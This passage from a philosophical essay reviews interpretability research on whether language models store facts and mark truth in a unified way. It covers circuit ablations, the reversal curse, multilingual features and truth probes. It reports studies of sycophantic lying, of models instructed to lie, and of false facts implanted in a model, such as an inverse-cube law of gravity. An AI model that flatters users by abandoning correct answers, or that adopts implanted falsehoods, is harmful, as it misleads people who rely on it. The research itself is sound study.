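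The result provides very little evidence about single-state unity, though. A hospital could send each of the 16 questions about a patient to a different doctor. If the doctors never conferred but had all trained at the same medical school and read the same notes, one number per patient would probably predict their answers very well. It would be high for patients whose notes looked worrying and low for the others. But no single state would produce all 16 answers, because each would come from a different doctor.

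The experiment resembles this hospital in that the model answered each question in a separate run. It reasoned from scratch and computed new activations each time, so no single set of activations caused all 16 answers. If the answers share an internal cause, it must be in the parameters, which the test does not examine.

The same goes for Davies' two readers, Syst, which uses general rules, and List, which has a separate entry for every string. Suppose that they answer medical questions instead. Syst forms one estimate for each patient and uses it for every decision. List has a table of 8,000 entries, one for each of 16 questions about each of 500 patients, and the entries happen to match what Syst would say. The test uses only the answers, so it must give both the same score. For List, z would describe a pattern across the entries, but List would not contain or use z.

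List would pass even the tests on new framings and domains, because its table could already contain entries for every bet. Those framings and domains were new to the formula that predicted the answers, but not necessarily to the system that gave them.

Testing a system on questions that are new to *it* is more revealing, because List has no entry for them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. The models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when the payoffs changed but the evidence did not. The researchers trained each model on examples that paired its original probability with the choice that followed from it. The models became much more coherent, in many cases even on subjects and framings left out of the training.

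Memorised answers could not explain that improvement, so the models must have learned something more general. But they could have learned it more than once. One mechanism might handle bets and another costs, with the same training making the two consistent.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies' condition to language models and reaches a similar conclusion about what behaviour can show. Two networks that differ as Syst and List do may be indistinguishable by their answers alone, but researchers could tell them apart by changing something inside each and counting how many answers change.

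## Looking inside for one stored fact

Elhelo and colleagues looked inside several language models to see whether one record supports all the ways a model can give the same fact. They ran two studies, one of how a model learns facts during training and one of what happens when they switch off parts of a trained model. The studies closely resemble Evans' tests of learning and loss, except that they compare several uses of one fact rather than many sentences that share a word.

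### Learning the same fact more than once

If every kind of question draws on one record, a model that has learned a fact for one kind should have it for the others too. The exception is a kind of question that the model can't yet handle. A model early in training may have a record of the French capital and still fail at multiple choice because it hasn't learned how multiple choice works. Elhelo and colleagues express the prediction as an inequality:

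E(f, t) ≤ max[E(f, other), E(t)]

Let f be a fact and t a format, such as multiple choice. E(f, t) is the point in training when the model first reliably gives f in format t. E(f, other) is when it first gives f in any other format, and E(t) is when it can first give at least a quarter of the facts in format t. Suppose a model first completes "The capital of France is" correctly at checkpoint 20 and reaches the one-quarter threshold for multiple choice at checkpoint 30. It should then pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 30.

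They tested 230 facts in six formats on 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout its training. They excluded pairs of fact and format that were unsuitable for testing the prediction, for example because the fact had appeared in that format first. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9 per cent violated the inequality. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

A single record could still produce some of these failures if records vary in strength. People can often pick Canberra from a list before they can name it unaided, and we don't conclude that they have two records of the Australian capital. The 7B model showed a similar pattern. The fact appeared on time in formats other than true-or-false judgement only 3 to 42 per cent of the time when the model could already choose the right answer from a set of options, compared with 40 to 90 per cent when it could already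 produce the answer itself. Some of the failures may also be noise, since a fact that appears one checkpoint late counts as a failure.

If strength were the whole explanation, the formats would come in the same order of difficulty for every fact. In a statistical test, Elhelo and colleagues found that the logarithm of the probability of a right answer is not simply the sum of one number for the fact and another for the format. In the finished model, 23 per cent of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format.

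This counts against a single record, but not decisively, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a model has a strong record for France and a weak one for Chad. It may be almost certain about France in every format, but answer correctly about Chad only in multiple choice. The gap between formats would be larger for Chad than for France, and the test would detect a combination effect even though each country has only one record.

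### Switching off one answer

The second study used four finished models. For each fact and format, an algorithm searched for a small set of components that the model needs for that answer and no other. The components were neurons, which process information at each word, and attention heads, which move information between words. The algorithm tried to minimise a total penalty:

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + β × L(size)

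The terms work as follows:

- *Necessity*: switching the components off should reduce the model's answer to a guess.
- *Sufficiency*: the researchers replace "France" in the question with a placeholder such as "xx", and then give the chosen components the activations they had for the original question. The right answer should return.
- *Specificity*: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
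- *Size*: the set should be small. The constant β determines how much this matters.

Such searches succeeded across the models and types of fact. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the components for one fact in one format reduced accuracy on that combination by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. Restoring the components' activations in the corrupted questions recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the reductions ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, and accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2 per cent.

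The algorithm had to choose different components for each format, so Elhelo and colleagues repeated the search without this restriction. The sets still barely overlapped. Of the neurons chosen for at least one of two formats, on average only 5 per cent were chosen for both. Because this is more than the 0.4 per cent expected by chance, they think the formats may share a very small core.

### A separate store or a separate route

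Imagine two spreadsheets that each display "Paris" in six cells, one for each of the traveller's dispositions. In one, somebody has typed "Paris" into all six. In the other, somebody has typed it once, in a separate cell, A1, and each of the six cells contains the formula "=A1". In both spreadsheets, clearing one of the six cells blanks that cell and leaves the other five unchanged.

A search for cells that affect only one display would therefore find the same six cells in both spreadsheets. It would never find A1, because it penalises cells that affect more than one display, and clearing A1 blanks all six. Elhelo and colleagues' algorithm has the same bias, so it can show that a model has components specific to one fact in one format, but not that the model has no shared record behind them.

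The sufficiency test doesn't establish where the fact is stored either. If we clear A1 and paste "Paris" into a formula cell, that cell will display "Paris" again, but that doesn't mean the fact was stored there. Likewise, the experiment pastes in activations, which may contain information that reached the components from elsewhere in the network.

Elhelo and colleagues consider the objection that separate circuits might read from a shared store. They reply that damaging the multiple-choice circuit would then impair recall of every fact in that format, and damaging the store would impair recall of the fact in every format. They observed neither effect. They add that a circuit serving only one fact in one format must already encode which fact it serves, so it makes no difference whether we call it a store or a route.

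The reply counts against the idea that all multiple-choice answers depend entirely on the components the algorithm found, as they would if those components were a general reader. But the formula cells are also specific to one display, and the algorithm was pushed to avoid anything like A1. The difference between a store and a route matters for single-state unity because only the spreadsheet with the formulas draws all six displays from one record.

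It would be odd for an engineer to give every fact its own route in every format, so I think the results somewhat favour separate storage. A more informative search would look for components whose removal harms answers about one fact in every format but spares answers about other facts. If a thorough search found none, the case for separate stores would be much stronger. Researchers could also implant a new fact and see which answers change.

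### Overlap, and what happens when the model reasons first

Some formats separated more cleanly than others. Elhelo and colleagues scored each set of components by averaging how far the ablation fell short of destroying the target answer, how much it changed other facts in the same format, and how much it changed the same fact in other formats. A perfectly separate set scores zero. Formats in which the model produces an answer averaged 0.11, and formats in which it chooses or judges one averaged 0.21. Part of this difference may not reflect shared storage, since a third of the score depends on how completely the ablation destroyed the target answer.

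Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the effect of switching off components. In one test, Gemma-2-9B had to identify the country a landmark is in. Switching off the components for a fact in the format under test lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered at once, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning also made the model depend more on the components for other formats. Switching off those whose loss did the most harm lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent for immediate answers, and by 11 to 31 per cent after reasoning.

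A model that reasons before answering a multiple-choice question may use its components for producing the fact to write something like "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", and then choose the option that matches that sentence. If so, components that are separate inside the network can still work together through the text. A dispositionalist could say that the damaged model still has much of the disposition to choose correctly, as long as it can reason first.

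### The same text in eight codes

Storing a fact several times seems wasteful, so we might expect training to merge the duplicates. Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this on small models in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. A model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens. They created up to eight copies of a list of 16,384 tokens, so that if "apple" was number 500 in the first copy, it was number 16,884 in the second. Each passage of ordinary training text used one copy throughout. The grammar and facts were the same across copies, but the model began with no indication that tokens 500 and 16,884 were the same word.

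Duplication slowed training. With eight copies, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as it did with one copy. Learning each copy from scratch could have taken about eight times as many, since each copy received an eighth of the text. Models with more copies also made worse predictions at the end of training, which suggests that the duplicate knowledge was using some of their capacity.

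Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that the networks could represent a unified solution, even though ordinary training from a random start did not find it. First, they gave all the copies of a word the same starting numbers, which training could then change. This model learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary. Second, they trained a model with one vocabulary and then duplicated what it had learned about each word. After brief further training, it did as well as a model with one vocabulary.

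Howe and Wingate trained models on translations, in which the same passage appeared in two of the codes, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions this did not improve their predictions of ordinary text. Translations did help with eight copies, although a model with about a billion parameters needed them to make up half of its training data. A model can therefore learn to convert one code into another without merging what it knows in each.

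In another experiment, they trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies could supply 83.8 per cent of the facts when continuing a biography. When the training data also presented the same facts as questions and answers, that figure fell to 18.8 per cent, even though the model answered the questions almost perfectly. Giving the two formats separate vocabularies raised it to 51.5 per cent, apparently because the formats then competed less for the model's capacity.

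A model that gives a fact almost every time in one format and less than a fifth of the time in another lacks some of the dispositions that go with believing it. But Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to strain a model of this size, and they acknowledge that compartmentalisation may disappear in larger models. The cloned vocabularies are also a worst case, because real languages and formats share clues such as names and numbers.

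### Facts that run in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided an earlier sign that models store facts in a fragmented way. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

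Reversing a fact can require changing the relation as well as swapping the names. If Alice is Bob's mother, then Bob is Alice's child. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the reversal curse by pairing each relation with its inverse. A model has the curse if it learns that A stands in a relation to B but cannot identify A when given B and the inverse relation.

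Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to the order of words in training, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the curse arises because networks represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. They overcame it with a different network design.

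A model can get better at answering questions about a fact without storing that fact in a single record. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, so that a model sometimes had to work out a celebrity's name from the description. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45.0 per cent for one model and 86.4 per cent for another. When the training never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero. Apparently the models had to practise producing the name and could not derive it from what they knew in the other direction.

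Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two remained far apart. Using a probe, the researchers found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse that distinguished reversals from all other pairs of facts. They conclude that the results are consistent with two separate entries for each fact, but acknowledge that they looked only for simple, linear connections.

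I think the comparison of activations is weaker evidence than the training result. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model answered. A fact and its reverse call for different answers, so the activations would probably differ even if both answers came from one record.

### What languages share

The best evidence for sharing comes from multilingual models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features led to the answer.

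The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and helped select the right word. Of 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten were among the most influential in all three, so the model produced the answer in similar but not identical ways.

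They tested this account by changing the original model's activations:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English question. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used.
- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
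- They replaced the features that track the language, and the answer came out in the new language.

These results are stronger evidence than overlap alone, because features from an English question had the same effect in French and Chinese. However, the first change required setting the synonym features to about six times their normal strength, and the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

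The sharing extended beyond opposites. When Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations, the active features overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the network were more specific to each language. English also had some special status as the default output language. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

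Other work supports this general picture. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that two eight-billion-parameter models use common features for grammatical concepts across very different languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across the languages, with separate mechanisms for turning those features into words.

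This is mainly evidence of shared-part unity, since a feature for smallness can contribute to many different thoughts. It doesn't conflict with Elhelo and colleagues' results, because their experiments varied the format of the question and kept the language the same. A model could use the same knowledge of France in English and French, and still need different components to name the capital and to pick it from a list.

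Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested for such transfer in a much smaller model, with 572 million parameters. They trained it first on English text, then on Persian text with every sentence mentioning the subjects of 500 facts removed. The model then had to choose the right Persian answer from five plausible options. It succeeded for 39.9 per cent of the facts it got right in English and 24.4 per cent of those it got wrong. When they left the Persian text intact, it succeeded for 59.7 per cent of the facts it got right in English.

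So some knowledge carried over, but not much. The model had also never seen the subjects' names in Persian script, and may have failed because it couldn't identify whom a question was about. A person who knows about Einstein but can't read his name in Persian would have the same trouble. Oji and colleagues also tried putting the names in uninformative Persian sentences, and the model did even worse, but those sentences may not help it connect the Persian name with the English one. As with the spreadsheets, the model could appear to have no record of a fact when it only lacks a way to reach the English knowledge.

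### One mechanism for portraits, beliefs and yesterday

A cup may be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in somebody's opinion. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether language models keep track of these contexts separately. They gave models short texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They then searched for a small part of the activations that controls which colour the model gives, so that copying that part from one run into another would switch the answer.

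A part found using one type of context also worked for the others, including beliefs, past events and hypothetical situations. On a scale from 0, for a random part of the same size, to 1, for the part's control over its own type of context, three models with about three billion parameters each scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. The same mechanism apparently helps to select the relevant colour in many contexts, which is another case of shared-part unity.

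Some evidence also points to separation. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that an automated research system ran on Pythia-1B, an older and smaller model. The task was to read about somebody with a false belief and then state either what that person believed or what was true. Switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent but preserved most of the accuracy about reality. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy about reality from 78 to 21 per cent, while accuracy on the belief rose to 100 per cent. These results and those of Steele and colleagues could both be right, because Steele and colleagues' scores compare one non-actual context with another, not with reality.

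Another of Steele and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on whether a single state underlies a belief's dispositions, because it compares what a model reports with what it infers. They gave the model Qwen2.5-3B the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna while red and brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of the activations controlled the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Changing a different part controlled the recipient every time but changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. After the first kind of change, the model might report that a blue cup was red and still send it to Anna.

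Unlike Elhelo and colleagues' search, this one did not penalise parts that affected both responses, so the separation is less likely to be a product of the method. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases.

Even so, both responses drew on the colour in the text. Steele and colleagues think the model goes back to the text each time it needs the colour, and picks it up through different features for reporting and for reasoning. That would be one store with two routes, like the spreadsheet with the formulas. But a model that answers from memory has no text stating the answer to go back to, so the experiment doesn't show whether its parameters contain one record of the French capital or several.

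## Looking inside for a shared marker of truth

A model might have a shared truth marker, the same internal mark on every claim it accepts, whether it has one record of the French capital or several. Researchers use probes to look for such a marker.

### How a probe finds a direction

Suppose that a model reads "The city of Paris is in France." At each layer it computes a list of activations for the final full stop, and by then these can carry information about the whole sentence. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

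p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is the average list over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ turns the weighted total into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers and training produced the weights 1.5 and −0.5. If h − μ is (2, 1) for the sentence about Paris and France, the total is 2.5 and the probe gives a probability of 92 per cent. If it is (−1, 1) for "The city of Paris is in Japan", the total is −2 and the probability is 12 per cent.

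In a real model the lists are much longer. One model that Poulis and colleagues tested has 4,096 numbers at each layer. We can think of each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and w as an arrow through it. The further a statement lies along the arrow, the more confidently the probe classifies it as true, so researchers call w a truth direction.

A truth direction that worked for every topic would be the closest thing in a network to Fodor's belief box, because it would mark all accepted claims the same way, regardless of their content or where the model stores them.

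### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, with other information, to decide what to write. They propose four standards for calling such a tag belief-like, all of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the tag is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, the tag could not help to explain why the model succeeds.
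- *Coherence*: the tags fit together. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the tag works for every subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on the tag when it produces text, in a way that suits a belief.

Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to show that a probe has found a marker of truth. The probe could instead be tracking what most Westerners believe, which matches the truth on nearly any list of settled facts and is also largely coherent. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found a more basic failure in some published probes, which classified more than 80 per cent of a set of common facts correctly but only 40 to 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences.

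Use is the hardest standard to test. If we edit a model's activations so that it treats "people" as singular, we know it should write "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because a model that informs people and a model that deceives them would both do better with true beliefs but would write opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a drop in skill. Suppose a model tells someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If we push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and this makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using the tag.

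### Must the marker be the same everywhere?

Herrmann and Levinstein's main argument for uniformity is practical. Researchers can train a probe only on questions whose answers they know, but want to use it on questions whose answers they don't, such as what a model really thinks of a job applicant. This can work only if the model marks both kinds of claim in the same way. They admit that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, though not "a single belief-like internal representation".

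The argument shows why a uniform marker would be convenient for researchers, but that convenience is not part of what belief is. Uniformity as Herrmann and Levinstein define it even depends on researchers' tools. They would count a model as highly uniform if it marked simple claims in early layers and combined claims in later ones, as long as researchers knew where to look for each.

A better argument might start from the fact that people combine beliefs about different subjects. Someone who believes that the train leaves at nine and that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes can work out when to set off. To do this, they must use both beliefs as premises, so the beliefs must have something in common. But that could be just the role they play, which is all that the belief box requires. Two differently marked beliefs could play the same role if the system that draws the conclusion can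 read both marks.

It is also uncertain whether human beliefs would pass. *Functional neuroimaging of belief, disbelief, and uncertainty* (2008) describes a search for signs of belief that do not depend on content. Fourteen adults judged statements in seven categories, including mathematics, geography, ethics and religion, during brain scans. A later study, *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, found that one region at the front of the brain was more active when people believed a statement than when they disbelieved it. This held in both groups of participants, for statements about God and for ordinary facts.

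That looks like a shared marker, but the region is also involved in emotion, reward and thinking about oneself, so it may have responded to how agreeing feels. A region also contains a great many neurons, so two topics could activate it through quite different patterns. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, suggest that different types of belief may recruit distinct regions. For confidence, which is closely related to belief, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, report some patterns that are shared across domains and others that are specific to one.

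If neuroscientists discovered that the brain marks claims about geography and arithmetic as true in different ways, I doubt anyone would conclude that people lack beliefs about one of those subjects. So uniformity seems to be a poor requirement for belief, though it seems a reasonable standard for a good measuring instrument.

### Cities, counting and sums

How uniform are the markers in language models? Poulis and colleagues tested four models with between two and nine billion parameters, and trained a separate probe at every layer. They used nine tasks in three groups:

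- *Retrieving facts*: a plain statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", a negated one such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", and two facts joined by "and".
- *Counting*: statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", with lists of two, five or six cities.
- *Arithmetic*: equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48.

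They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher.

In the model they studied most closely, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements was nearly perfect on other plain statements as early as the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they classified true negations as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements correctly.

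A probability near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so the early layers still carried information about the facts. One simple explanation is that they represent whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, which makes the plain sentence true and its negation false. A probe that detects this match would classify every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and a direction that does not reverse accounted for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the direction that does not reverse accounted for more.

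So a researcher who looked only at layer 7 could find a very accurate "truth" direction that had nothing to do with whether the whole sentence was true, but the later layers do contain something better.

The better marker also has limits. At layer 25, probes trained on plain facts worked well on negated and joined facts but much worse on counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Scores dropped as soon as the list reached three cities. With only two, the model can check each city separately and doesn't need to count. Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

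Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are less universal than others had thought. But the failures on longer tasks are hard to interpret as evidence about belief, because the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions. Someone who glances at the sentence about five cities without counting has no opinion about whether it is true. Similarly, if the model had not finished counting by the final full stop, it had no judgement about the sentence to mark. The probe that scored 0.82 shows that the model had some information about the answer, but the probe should have scored higher if the model had settled on one.

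Adding instructions also changed the direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Several differently worded instructions produced directions similar to one another. But when they kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the original. Much of the change may therefore come from the model preparing to reply rather than from the request to judge the statement.

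### One marker or several added together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much broader transfer across five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model than any that Poulis and colleagues tested. They also explain that probes pointing in very different directions, even at right angles, can still classify the same statements alike, because activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. The ordinary angles between probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well they transferred, while a measure that discounts the directions along which activations barely vary accounted for 98 per cent.

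The same probes did little better than chance on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its view, in which case a probe for belief should not flag a lie.

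When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the subjects at once, including the sycophantic answers, it worked on all of them. They take this to show that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. This is weaker evidence for a shared marker than it sounds, because a single direction can separate true statements from false ones even when each subject has its own marker. Suppose that a network has one number that is 1 for true statements about cities, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and another number that does the same for sums. A probe trained on both subjects can classify every statement correctly by giving each number a weight of 1.

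A probe trained only on cities would not learn to weight the number for sums, so it would fail on sums. Success on a subject the probe never trained on is therefore much better evidence of a shared marker. Ying and colleagues found such transfer among their five types. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on equations with one operation scored 0.96 on facts about cities when no instruction was given.

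The difference matters for *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, in which Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. They report strong accuracy, moderate coherence and reliable changes in behaviour when they pushed activations along the probe's direction. They also report uniformity, but for probes trained on diverse data, and such probes could be adding up several markers.

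Ying and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the directions they found. In a smaller model, they altered the activations along each direction and measured the change in the odds of the right answer over a wrong one. Most of the specific directions raised these odds, by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which had done best on uniformity, lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

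### A marker that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They gave Google's Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with an answer filled in, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. After a few exchanges, the probe's classifications reversed. It had apparently learned to detect the answer expected in context, which is normally the factual one. The researchers then trained a better probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to identify factual answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

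Even the better probe reversed some of its classifications in longer conversations. The researchers replayed conversations that the model had not written as if it had. In one, the model came to claim that it was conscious. In another, it praised the power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The probe's classifications on general science stayed roughly the same, but those on the topic of conversation reversed. By the end, it classed "yes" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", where the researchers counted "no" as correct.

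The model's answers changed as well. It answered 86 per cent of the questions about consciousness correctly before the conversation and 36 per cent after it. For questions about chakras, the figure fell from 78 per cent to zero. So the flip shows that the probe does not reliably track what is true, but it may still track what the model accepts. A marker of belief would also have flipped if the conversation had persuaded the model.

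Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model is playing a role. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings changed with the speaker. People do not normally change their minds with each line of a dialogue, but actors say whatever their part requires. The marker seems to track what the current speaker is committed to. It does not track everything in the text, since the readings changed much less when the conversation contained an explicitly fictional story. Someone who attributes beliefs to a conversation rather than to the model could accept this as belief, but a belief that lasted only until the other character spoke would be a strange one.

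The effect of an intervention can also change over a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction in the activations just before the model answers, which predicts whether it will say "yes". Pushing the activations along this direction at the start of a conversation made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often. In the consciousness conversation, the push had much the same effect throughout. Because this direction is different from the one for factual answers, the experiment does not tell us whether the model uses the factual one. But it does show that intervening on a direction can have one effect in one context and a different effect in another.

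### Truth, popularity and acceptance

A probe learns whatever best separates the statements that people have labelled true from those they have labelled false. That could be their wording, which is the easiest possibility to check. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only the words of each statement, and on most sets of statements these classifiers do little better than chance. After training on sentences about cities, the word-only classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, while probes on two models scored 0.96 and 0.99. But when the training sentences all used "larger" to compare two numbers and the test sentences used "smaller", the classifier got every answer wrong, and the probe on the smaller of the two models got only 7 per cent right. In that case the probe may well have relied on something close to the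 wording.

Other confusions are harder to rule out. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that models learn by imitating human text, so a probe probably detects some mixture of what is true and what people widely accept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. It also offers some reassurance, since a probe that separates errors believed in a past era from other falsehoods pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to the truth probe's. For belief, the most useful test cases are falsehoods that the model has learned as true, because a marker of truth and a marker of belief should disagree on them.

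Friedman and Duede raise a problem that would remain even then. People can accept a claim, treating it as settled for some purpose, without believing it. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Acceptance guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it could satisfy all four standards. To tell the two apart, we have to observe across many situations whether the attitude changes with the evidence or with what is at stake. The swings in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument look more like acceptance.

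### Present but unused

A neural network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks that process sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each bracket was, but removing the part of the activations that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

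A network can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change it, although probes could recover little about the count. So a failed probe doesn't prove that a network lacks a marker.

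In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to truth. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and split its activations into features. Of the 100 features that a truth probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 features that were important for both the probe and the answer changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing 16 that were important only for the probe changed 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for features chosen at random.

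The model therefore uses part of what the probe reads, but it is unclear what that part represents. Of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False". In Tiwari and colleagues' explanation, the shared features count as evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model toward "False". But the model was instructed to lie, and a liar who loses some of the evidence that a statement is true should become less inclined to call it false. The features therefore seem closer to a marker of the answer "True" than of what the model takes to be true. However, the model followed the instruction only about 60 per cent of the time, so it may not have been reasoning as a liar would.

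## What interpretability can settle on each theory

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a language model can come to believe a falsehood. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared the model's behaviour with the results of probing its internal states.

### Twenty-four false facts

The facts came in four groups, from most to least plausible:

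- *After the cutoff*: events too recent for the model's original training data to contradict, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- *Before the cutoff*: false but conceivable events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- *Subtle*: technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
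- *Egregious*: claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then divide the force between them by eight, when it really divides it by four.

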